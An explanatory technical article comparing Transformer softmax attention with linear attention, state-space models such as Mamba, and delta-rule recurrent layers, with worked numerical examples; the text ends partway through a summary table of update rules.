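# Alternatives to Transformer Attention: State-Space, Linear-Attention and Hybrid Language Models, and What They Share with the Transformer

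## Attention, recurrence and inductive bias

A language model is a neural network that reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Most language models since 2018 have been Transformers. Their central operation, attention, compares each token with all the tokens before it. Computers can make these comparisons in parallel, but the amount of computation rises steeply with the length of the text. Since 2020 researchers have developed layers that need less computation, including state-space models and linear attention, which compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. Some developers build whole models from these layers, and others combine them with attention in hybrid models. How closely these models behave like Transformers depends on both the layers that differ and the parts they share.

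Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which predate attention, read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. The best-known type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997. RNNs lose information over long texts, so researchers later added attention to them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a translation model that used attention without recurrence. The Transformer soon replaced RNNs across language processing. Recurrence returned from 2020 in a simplified, linear form that trains in parallel, as attention does. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists hybrid models trained on as many as 36 trillion tokens.

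### Next-token prediction and the Transformer block

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, the loss at that position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* is one half, 2.30 if it is one tenth, and zero if it is 1. An optimiser then changes the model's weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

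A Transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers from a learned table (512 numbers in the 2017 model, thousands in large current ones). A stack of similar blocks then revises the vector. In each block, the token mixer, which in a Transformer is attention, moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer, a small network, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received, and researchers call the running sum through the stack the residual stream. After the last block, one more learned map turns the final vector into next-token probabilities. Because the feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, information from earlier text can reach a position only through the token mixer.

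### Softmax attention and what it costs

Three learned linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Attention takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far (multiply matching entries, then add up). The higher a token's score, the more of its value goes into the output. For token *t*:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_{t,i}\,v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

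Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax, which consists of the exponentials and the division by their sum, turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with *d*. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient.

Suppose a text has three tokens, each key has four entries (so √*d* is 2), and each value is a single number. The third token's query is (1, 1, 0, 0).

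| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 10 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 20 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 30 |

The output is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 20 + 0.090 × 30, or about 14.2. Doubling the query doubles the scores and raises the first token's weight to 0.87. With an even larger query, the output is almost exactly 10, the first token's value, so the layer can look up one earlier item anywhere in the text and return it almost unchanged. Real layers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

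The weighted sum does not depend on the order of the tokens. If tokens 1 and 2 swapped places, the third token's output would stay the same. Transformers therefore need a separate signal for position, and the 2017 model added a pattern of sines and cosines to the token vectors.

In the example, the first token is compared with one key, the second with two and the third with three, for a total of six comparisons. A text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so 1,000 tokens take 500,500 comparisons and 2,000 tokens take 2,001,000. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. This was a good tradeoff in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues put the number of operations at *n*² × *d* for an attention layer and *n* × *d*² for a classical recurrent layer, where *d* is now the full length of the token vector. Ignoring constant factors, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as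 recurrence for a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, but almost 200 times as many for a text of 100,000 tokens.

Generating text requires additional memory because each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Later tokens have no effect on earlier ones, so these keys and values never change. A program that did not store them would have to process the entire text again for every new token, as Raschka illustrates step by step. Practical systems store them in a KV cache, so each new token requires only its own query, key and value and one pass over the stored keys and values.

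The cache grows by a fixed amount per token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes as 2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per head × tokens × bytes per number, where the 2 accounts for keys and values. For Llama-3-70B, a Transformer Meta released in 2024, this comes to 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 42 GB, and a million tokens take 328 GB, more than four Nvidia H100 accelerators can hold. The model's weights take 140 GB, but many users can share one copy of them, while each text needs its own cache. The hardware also has to read the whole cache for each new token, and with long texts these reads limit generation speed more than arithmetic does.

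Designers have made the cache smaller, but it still grows linearly with context length. Llama-3-70B shares each stored key and value among eight query heads. Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 hybrid, uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Its cache still grows by 65,536 bytes per token and reaches 8 GiB at 128K tokens, according to *Minima-KV* (2026), a paper on cache compression.

### Recurrence and its fixed-size state

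A recurrent layer stores no list of past tokens. It keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with each token:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the smallest case, the state is a single number, and each update halves it and adds the new input. Starting from zero, inputs of 10, 20 and 30 give states of 10, 25 and 42.5. After a million inputs the state is still one number, and the millionth update takes as much computation as the first. But the state loses information. Inputs of 0 and 25 give the same state as 10 and 20, so the two histories can't be distinguished from the state afterward. A larger state can distinguish more histories, but a state of *B* bits can distinguish at most 2^*B*. The update rule also makes the state depend on input order, so 20 followed by 10 gives 20, while 10 followed by 20 gives 25.

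A recurrent layer needs much less memory than a full-attention layer on long texts. Using the settings of Olmo 3, an open Transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, Merrill and colleagues calculate that one full-attention layer with shared keys and values stores 128 MiB for a text of 32K tokens. A recurrent layer of the type they use stores 1.05 MiB for a text of any length. For a complete model, *RIFT* (2026), another paper on cache compression, puts the recurrent state of the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B at about 49.5 MiB per request.

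Classical RNNs also had these advantages, but the Transformer still displaced them, largely because they trained slowly. The function *f* in an LSTM is nonlinear, because the old state passes through squashing functions and gates at every step. Each state has to wait for the previous one, so even a processor with thousands of parallel units must work through the text one position at a time. The introductory text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights, has the same limitation. Training time therefore grows in proportion to text length, however much hardware is available. An attention layer avoids this because it can make all its comparisons at once.

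A linear recurrence does not have to be computed one step at a time. Under the halving rule, the third state equals ¼*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + *x*₃, and a computer can work out different parts of such a sum at the same time and join them afterwards. The recurrent layers developed since 2020 rely on this property. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) compute nonlinear recurrences in parallel too. They treat all the steps of an RNN as one system of equations, guess every state at once and correct the guesses by Newton's method, in which each round of correction is a linear problem. Three rounds were enough for their networks, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than step-by-step computation. They used it to train LSTM-type models with 7 billion parameters, after simplifying the networks so that the components of the state no longer mix within the recurrent layer.

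### Three senses of inductive bias

Training data alone do not determine what a model will do with new text. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, give the example of a quiz question: if *f*(3) is 6, what is *f*(4)? The answer could be 6 (the function is constant), 7 (it adds three) or 8 (it doubles), and some function fits any other number. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one answer when the data allow several. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, trace the definition to Mitchell (1980). They explain that a strong bias reduces the number of examples needed but makes the learner less flexible, and that a bias that does not suit the task makes the result worse. Optimisers, normalisation and data augmentation also carry biases in this broad sense. Teney, Jiang and colleagues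 (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, restrict the term to what the architecture contributes, which is the useful meaning for comparing architectures. Even in this narrower sense, people who say that two architectures have "the same inductive bias" may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the architectures can represent the same computations. This is usually called expressivity, and it concerns whether any setting of the weights performs the computation, not whether training would find that setting. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) lists this gap between expressivity and learnability among its limitations. Expressivity determines which solutions are available, and inductive bias is a preference among them. Merrill and colleagues mention the classical view that there is a tradeoff between the two, but argue that designers should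 make architectures as expressive as they can while keeping them trainable, since deep networks seem to lean towards simple solutions anyway. A comparison should still cover both, because no amount of data will teach a model a rule that none of its weight settings can carry out.

A second meaning is that the architectures learn the same things first, or from equally few examples. Small changes to an architecture can affect this. Teney and colleagues kept the Transformer's layout but replaced its fixed nonlinear functions with curves fitted to one task, then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, the altered models learned two to three times faster than the standard Transformer. The same things can also be hard for different architectures to learn. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive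 Bias for Neural Language Models*, measured how uncertain the next symbol of a language is, given only the few symbols before it. The greater this local uncertainty, the harder the language was to learn for both Transformers and LSTMs.

The third meaning, the one in the quiz, is that the architectures pick the same rule when several fit. Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested this by training each type of network 100 times from different random starts on as little as one example. In one task, the example mapped 40 *a*'s to 40 *b*'s, and the test inputs were somewhat shorter or longer. Over 97% of the Transformers wrote 40 *b*'s regardless of the input, while every LSTM without attention wrote as many *b*'s as there were *a*'s. When the example used only 10 letters, none of the LSTMs counted. In another task, four short strings fit both "output the middle symbol" and "output the fifth symbol". On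 new strings, 69% of the Transformers and 30% of the LSTMs with attention always followed the middle-symbol rule. No network of either type always followed the fifth-symbol rule, whereas every convolutional network did.

Transformers and LSTMs agreed on which languages are hard and on the middle-symbol rule, but differed on counting. The networks in the quiz-like tasks had a single layer and trained on almost no data, whereas far fewer rules would fit the data of a model trained on trillions of tokens. The experiments still show that agreement in one sense is poor evidence for agreement in another.

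### What the compared models have in common

A recurrent or hybrid language model is usually a Transformer with a different token mixer in some or all of its blocks. The tokeniser, feed-forward layers, residual stream, optimiser and next-token objective stay much the same, and often the training text does too. Danieli and colleagues replaced the attention in an existing Transformer design with their RNN cells. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B with recurrent ones and made small adjustments elsewhere, which gave a hybrid with 7.0 billion parameters, against 6.8 billion in the original. These similarities make differences between the models fairly easy to interpret. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, attribute the gap in loss between the original and the hybrid mainly to the mixer.

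Similarities are harder to interpret, because any of the shared parts may have produced them. The clearest example is *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which examined the learned vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 in models of about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens. In Transformers, two kinds of linear recurrent model and LSTMs, these vectors had a pattern that repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The same pattern appears in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so we can learn almost nothing about two architectures from finding it in both.

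A stricter test measured how well a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The Transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, one of the recurrent models, scored 78, while the LSTM stayed at chance. The LSTM also learned the structure when given residual connections, so its failure was not due to its older mixer alone. The tokeniser also affected whether the structure appeared. Transformers trained only on nine-digit addition, where a number spans several tokens, developed it reliably, while those trained on three-digit addition, where each number is a single token, did not. The effect of the optimiser depended on the architecture. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised the last-digit score from 72 to 85 for the Transformer and from 70 to 78 for Gated DeltaNet, but lowered it from 80 to 77 for Mamba-2, the other linear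 recurrent model.

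## How the recurrent layers compute, and what they share with attention

The equations of the token mixers do not depend on the parts that the models share, and they show that attention and recurrence are more closely related than their names suggest. Linear attention is attention without the softmax, and removing the softmax makes a fixed-size state possible. State-space models come from control theory, but the one in Mamba-2 is linear attention with a forgetting factor. Most newer layers start from one of these two and change how the state forgets.

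### Linear attention

Softmax attention gives token *i* a weight proportional to exp(*q*·*k*), so the layer needs every earlier key at hand whenever a new query arrives. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a dot product of two transformed vectors, φ(*q*)·φ(*k*). The function φ, the feature map, is fixed. Theirs makes every entry positive, so the weights stay positive as well. The output for token *t* becomes

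$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \left(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(q_t)\right) v_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_t)}$$

The query now enters every term as a plain factor, so it can move outside both sums, just as 2 × 5 + 3 × 5 equals (2 + 3) × 5:

$$o_t = \frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t\cdot\phi(q_t)}, \qquad S_t=\sum_{i=1}^t v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top,\qquad z_t=\sum_{i=1}^t\phi(k_i)$$

Here *vk*ᵀ is an outer product, a matrix with a row for each entry of *v* and a column for each entry of *k*. Neither *S* nor *z* contains a query. Each new token adds one outer product to *S* and one vector to *z*, and the layer can then discard that token's key and value. This makes the layer recurrent, with a matrix as its state.

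Later models usually simplify this further. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, explain that the denominator can cause numerical instability, so recent work drops it, and that φ is often just the identity. That leaves

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The three tokens in the softmax example had keys (2, 2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and values 10, 20 and 30. After these tokens, the state of linear attention is the single row (60, 20, 30, 0). Reading it with the query (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 80, which equals 4 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 0 × 30. Dividing by the sum of the scores, 6, gives 13.3, close to the 14.2 of softmax attention. Doubling the query pushed the softmax output towards 10, but it leaves the 13.3 unchanged. Linear attention can still return exactly 10 with a query such as (0, 1,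 0, 0), which is at right angles to the second and third keys.

That condition limits how much the state can hold. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out that a *d*-dimensional space can contain at most *d* mutually orthogonal keys. Once a layer stores more associations than that, retrieving one also retrieves parts of others. Softmax attention does not have this limit, because its exponentials can magnify a small difference between two keys until one of them gets nearly all the weight.

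A larger feature map brings linear attention closer to softmax attention but requires a larger state. Reproducing the squared dot product exactly takes a feature map with *d*² entries for keys of *d* numbers, or 16,384 entries when *d* is 128, and reproducing the exponential takes infinitely many. Katharopoulos and colleagues could therefore write any causal Transformer layer as a recurrent network in principle, but a layer with the exact softmax would need an infinitely large state.

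The same equations predate the Transformer. Schlag and colleagues trace them to networks Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, in which one network learned to change another's weights by adding outer products to them. In this reading, *S* is a small weight matrix that the layer updates at every token, and researchers still call such layers fast weight programmers.

### S4 and Mamba

State-space models start from a system that changes continuously in time. Its state *h* is a vector of *N* numbers, its input *x* and output *y* are single numbers, and three learned sets of parameters *A*, *B* and *C* govern it:

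$$h'(t) = A\,h(t) + B\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,h(t)$$

Text arrives in separate tokens, so the model needs a version that moves in steps of some length Δ. If the input stays constant during each step, the exact solution is

$$h_t = \bar{A}\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t, \qquad \bar{A} = e^{\Delta A}, \qquad \bar{B} = A^{-1}(e^{\Delta A} - I)\,B$$

When the state is a single number and *A* = −1, *B* = 2, *C* = 1 and Δ = 0.693, this gives Ā = ½ and B̄ = 1, which is the halving rule of the earlier example. A real layer applies such a system separately to each channel of the token vector, so its state has *N* numbers per channel.

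*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced S4, which treats the continuous system, the recurrence and a convolution as three forms of the same model. Writing out the recurrence in full gives the convolution, in which each output is a sum of the inputs so far, weighted from newest to oldest by CB̄, CĀB̄, CĀ²B̄ and so on (1, ½, ¼ for the halving rule). Because these weights are the same at every position, the model can compute all outputs at once in training, then use the recurrence to generate text. S4 also gave *A* a special structure to make this computation practical. Most successors simplified it to a diagonal matrix, so each number in the state decays independently.

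The fixed weights are also S4's weakness on text. Under the halving rule, the input from five tokens ago always gets a weight of 1/32, whether it was a name or a comma, while attention weights depend on content. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) illustrates the problem with a task in which the model must copy a few marked tokens scattered at random among filler. A plain S4 model scored 18%, and the same model scored 97% once the layer's parameters depended on the input.

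That change defines Mamba. The layer computes Δ, *B* and *C* afresh from each token and keeps only *A* fixed:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The entries of *A* are negative, so a large Δ shrinks the old state towards zero and gives the new token a large weight. A Δ near zero keeps almost all of the old state and adds very little of the new token. Gu and Dao show that, in the smallest case, the exact solution becomes *h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*x*ₜ, where *g*ₜ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the token. RNNs have used gates of this kind since the LSTM. Mamba's gate depends only on the layer's current input, not on its state, so the update stays linear in that state.

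The released code computes the formula above. The *Mamba* paper also gave the exact solution for the input term. The simpler version had no formal justification until *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) derived it as an approximation of the underlying integral.

### Mamba-2 and the state-space duality

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified Mamba and found attention inside it. In Mamba the *N* state numbers of a channel decay at different rates. In Mamba-2 they all decay by one factor α, recomputed for every token. Mamba-2 also groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, which share the same *B* and *C*. The state of a head is then a matrix, and the update is

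$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The symbols here are the attention ones. *B* takes the place of the key, *C* of the query and the input *x* of the value. Writing the recurrence out in full gives

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \left(\alpha_t\,\alpha_{t-1}\cdots\alpha_{i+1}\right)\left(q_t\cdot k_i\right) v_i$$

If every α is 1, this is linear attention. If α is a constant below 1, it is RetNet, an earlier recurrent layer. In general, it is linear attention with each old token's weight multiplied by all the decay factors since that token. Dao and Gu use the term state-space duality for the fact that the same function has both a recurrent form, which takes time proportional to the length of the text, and an attention form, which compares every pair of tokens.

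The equivalence is exact, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It holds between state-space models whose decay is a single number per head and token, and linear attention with a mask that multiplies each attention score by a product of per-token decays. It excludes the original Mamba, because its state numbers decay at different rates and one mask cannot describe them all. It also excludes softmax attention. Dao and Gu drop the softmax as the first step of the comparison, and they concede in a footnote that the connections hold only for "certain flavors of attention". They add that the title is a tribute to *Transformers are RNNs*.

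No state of fixed size can reproduce softmax attention on texts of every length. Attention weights can be written as a table in which each row is a reading position and each column an earlier token. Dao and Gu prove that for a state-space model with *N* state numbers, every block of this table has rank at most *N*, meaning that at most *N* of its rows are independent and the others are combinations of them. Suppose three earlier tokens have the one-number keys 0, 1 and 2, and three later tokens have the queries 0, 1 and 2. The dot products form the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 4), which are all multiples of one row, so a single state number is enough. Softmax uses the exponentials of these products, which form the rows (1, 1, 1), (1, *e*, *e*²) and (1, *e*², *e*⁴). These rows are independent, and remain so when each is divided by its sum. With a thousand different keys the rank can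 be a thousand, and the state would then need at least a thousand numbers.

The duality is strong evidence about how these layers compute, but weak evidence about how the models behave. It lets engineers move ideas such as heads and fast matrix kernels from Transformers to state-space models. It also shows that both kinds of layer output a sum of earlier values weighted by content. But it leaves out the part of attention that lets a Transformer pick one earlier item out of thousands. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained language models rely on that ability often enough for the difference to matter.

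Dao and Gu consider two of the differences advantages of Mamba-2. Dropping the softmax avoids some known oddities of attention weights, such as large weights on tokens that carry little information. The decay encodes token order, which attention can't do without a separate position signal, and lets the content of the text determine how quickly a token's influence fades with distance.

### Overwriting: the delta rule

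A layer that only adds to its state cannot replace a value it has stored. Suppose a layer stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and later stores 5 under the same key, as it might when a program sets a variable twice. The state of plain linear attention goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (8, 0), and reading it with the query (1, 0) returns 8 instead of 5.

Schlag and colleagues replaced the addition with a correction, borrowing a learning rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer first reads what the state currently returns for the new key, then moves it some fraction β of the way to the new value:

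$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top = S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The layer computes β, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token. In the second form, the bracket erases old content and the last term writes new content. With β = 1, the layer reads 3, which is 2 less than the new value of 5, and adds 2 × (1, 0). The state becomes (5, 0) and the query returns 5. With β = ½, the query would return 4. Full erasure at β = 1 requires keys of length one, so these layers normalise their keys. The resulting model is DeltaNet.

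All of these layers return a weighted sum of the two stored values, and the weights show how the layers differ:

| Layer | Weight on 3 | Weight on 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | ½ | ½ | 4 |
| Linear attention | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Mamba-2 with α = ½ | ½ | 1 | 6.5 |
| DeltaNet with β = 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Softmax attention returns the average because two identical keys get identical scores. In a real Transformer, the position signal makes the two keys differ, so a trained head can learn to favour the later one. Mamba-2 could also come close to 5 if α were near zero, but that would erase everything else in the head's state. If the state also held the value 7 under the key (0, 1), the settings in the table would reduce that value to 3.5 in Mamba-2 and leave it at 7 in DeltaNet.

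Overwriting one value leaves the others intact only when the keys are at right angles. Suppose the state (3, 7) stores 3 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), and the layer writes 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps both. The layer first reads 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.4 under the new key. To change that to 5, it subtracts 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves the state at (1.56, 5.08). The new key now returns exactly 5, but the key (1, 0) returns 1.56 instead of 3. Softmax attention avoids this problem because the entries in its KV cache never change.

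Each delta-rule update can also be read as one step of gradient descent, with learning rate β, on the squared error between the value the state returns for a key and the value it should return. Plain linear attention also takes gradient descent steps, but its objective only rewards agreement between the two values, so the size of each step does not depend on what the state already holds. Yang, Wang and colleagues offer this difference as an intuitive explanation of why linear attention is worse at recall.

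### Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention

DeltaNet edits the state under one key per token. That is too slow when a text changes subject and most of the state becomes useless at once, while Mamba-2 can clear a whole head in one step but cannot aim. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

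An α near 0 clears the head's state, and an α near 1 leaves nearly the pure delta rule. Starting from the state (3, 7), writing 5 under the key (1, 0) with α = 0.9 and β = 1 gives (5, 6.3). The new 5 replaces the old 3, and the rest of the state shrinks by a tenth. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh reported better results with this layer than with either of the two methods it combines, and several recent hybrid models use it.

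Models that use Gated DeltaNet do not all use the same formula. In Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues double β in the erase term and remove it from the write:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top$$

Here β = ½ erases the old value completely, and a larger β flips its sign, so that 3 becomes −3 when β reaches 1. The flip makes the layer more expressive on state tracking. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear keep the version without the doubling. Each of Olmo Hybrid's 30 heads has a state of 192 × 96 numbers.

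Kimi Delta Attention comes from the Kimi Team's Kimi Linear model of 2025. It replaces the single α with a vector of decay rates, one for each channel of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update in three steps: decay the state, read the old value under the new key, and correct it. With *D*ₜ for the diagonal matrix of decay rates, the steps combine into

$$S_t = S_{t-1}D_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

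When all the decay rates are equal, Kimi Delta Attention is the same as Gated DeltaNet. With a third channel added to the example, the state is (3, 7, 9), and a token again writes 5 under the first channel with β = 1. Gated DeltaNet with α = ½ produces (5, 3.5, 4.5). Kimi Delta Attention with decay rates close to 1, 1 and 0 produces roughly (5, 7, 0), so one token replaces the first entry, keeps the second and clears the third. β is still one number, so the erasure itself is no more selective than in Gated DeltaNet.

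*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difference that appears over many tokens. A single α per token can be factored out of a long chain of updates, so Gated DeltaNet behaves like DeltaNet with an overall fade. Kimi Delta Attention's separate rates cannot be moved past the erase steps, and they change the directions in which later tokens erase. Both layers are widely used. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for example, is an open 80-billion-parameter model that combines Kimi Delta Attention with full attention.

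### One general form

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, wrote down an update that contains most of these layers. In the notation used here it is

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(D_t + a_t b_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top$$

The diagonal matrix *D* decays the state channel by channel. The outer product of *a* and *b* erases the state along one direction, and the last term writes to it. Linear attention (*D* = *I*) and Mamba-2 (*D* = α*I*) have no erase term, while the DeltaNet family builds *a* and *b* from the key for the upcoming write. The review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) likewise treats Mamba-2, RetNet, Gated DeltaNet and several other models as fast weight programmers with different update rules.

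RWKV-7 belongs to an open-source series of recurrent language models. Its distinctive choice is to erase under one key, κ, and write under another:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(D_t - \kappa_t(\eta_t\odot\kappa_t)^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and η is a vector, so each channel has its own erase strength. The layer makes both keys by rescaling the channels of one vector, so they are not independent. Peng and colleagues keep every decay rate above about 0.55 for stable training, so the decay alone cannot empty the state in a single token, whereas Gated DeltaNet's can.

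Mamba-3 has no erase term and changes Mamba-2 in three other ways. First, each update mixes in the previous token's write as well as the current one:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \lambda_t\Delta_t\,v_t k_t^\top + (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\,\alpha_t\,v_{t-1}k_{t-1}^\top$$

The layer computes λ, between 0 and 1, from the token, and reduces to Mamba-2 when λ = 1. The extra term comes from a more accurate approximation of the continuous system. It also partly replaces the short convolution that earlier recurrent models placed before the layer, and Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 can do without that convolution.

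The second change makes the state complex-valued. Multiplying by a complex decay factor shrinks a pair of state numbers and rotates it by an angle that depends on the token. Many Transformers also rotate queries and keys to mark position, a technique called rotary embedding, but there the angle depends only on the token's position. Rotating the state lets Mamba-3 solve state-tracking tasks that Mamba-2 cannot.

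The third change lets Mamba-3 write several outer products at once per head and token, as the product of two narrow matrices, whereas Mamba-2 writes only one. This takes up to four times as much arithmetic per generated token but hardly any more time, because moving the state in and out of memory was the bottleneck. Mamba-3 is still an instance of the state-space duality, since it can be written as linear attention with a more elaborate mask.

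Designers were still refining the erase step in 2026. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) separates the address a layer erases from the address it writes to, which RWKV-7 had already done differently. Gated DeltaNet-2, by Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, gives erasing and writing separate strengths for each channel. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) adds a second direction of erasure. Siems and colleagues keep the formula of Kimi Delta Attention but allow decay rates down to −1 and β up to 2. Together, these two changes can rotate the state much as Mamba-3 does, but without complex numbers.

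### Why these layers train in parallel

Each of these updates multiplies the old state by one quantity and adds another, and neither quantity depends on the state. Two successive updates can therefore be combined into one of the same kind. Under the halving rule, an input of 20 turns *h* into *h*/2 + 20, and an input of 30 turns the result into *h*/4 + 40. Starting from 10, applying the two updates in turn or the combined update once gives 42.5. One processor can combine the updates for tokens 1 and 2 while another combines those for tokens 3 and 4, and further rounds combine the results. Computing the final state for a text of 1,024 tokens takes about 10 such rounds.

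Mamba trains with a parallel scan, a procedure of this type that suits states small enough to fit in a processor's fastest memory. For the matrix states of linear attention and its relatives, moving a whole matrix for every token would be too slow, so these layers use the two forms of the duality together. The program cuts the text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens. Within a chunk, it compares every token with the earlier ones directly, as attention does. The state carries information from earlier chunks.

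A text of 32,768 tokens splits into 512 chunks of 64 tokens. Computing attention within the chunks takes about 1.06 million comparisons, while full attention takes 537 million. The state then passes from chunk to chunk in 512 steps instead of 32,768. The chunk length sets the balance between recurrence and attention, since chunks of one token would give the plain recurrence and a single chunk would give the full attention form. Dao and Gu's version of this algorithm ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan. It became faster than an optimised softmax attention at about 2,000 tokens, and was six times as fast at 16,000.

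DeltaNet was harder to parallelise, since each write depends on what the state returns for the new key, and the state depends on all the writes before. Its first training algorithm went through the text one token at a time, which kept the layer out of large models for three years. Yang, Wang and colleagues solved the problem by rewriting DeltaNet as linear attention with corrected values:

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i k_i^\top, \qquad u_t = \beta_t\Big(v_t - \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} u_i\,(k_i\cdot k_t)\Big)$$

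In the overwrite example, *u* is 3 for the first token and 5 − 3 = 2 for the second, and reading the state gives 3 + 2 = 5. Computing the corrections requires only the keys and values, not the full state at each token. Within a chunk, the erase steps combine into a compact form that takes two vectors per token instead of a matrix, so a few matrix multiplications can process the whole chunk. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention use extensions of this algorithm.

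The rewriting also shows how DeltaNet differs from attention. In linear attention, the weight on an earlier value depends on its own key and the current query. In softmax attention, it also depends on the other keys, but only through the sum in the denominator, so a higher score for one token lowers the weights of all the others. In DeltaNet, the weight also depends on the order of the text, because a later token with a similar key reduces the weight of an earlier one.

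### The layers side by side

The table gives each layer's update for one head, or for one channel in S4 and Mamba. *S* is a matrix with one row per entry of the value and one column per entry of the key, and *D* is a diagonal matrix of decay rates. A layer with a matrix state reads it by computing *S*ₜ*q*ₜ.

| Layer | Update rule | State | Compared with softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Append $k_t$ and $v_t$ to the cache | All keys and values, growing with the text | |
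| Linear attention | $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | Matrix | Keeps queries, keys and values; drops the softmax and the separate record of each token |
| S4 | $h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t$ | $N$ numbers per channel | Keeps a weighted sum of the past, but the weights depend only on distance |
| Mamba | $h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$ | $N$ numbers per channel | Weights depend on content; no softmax |
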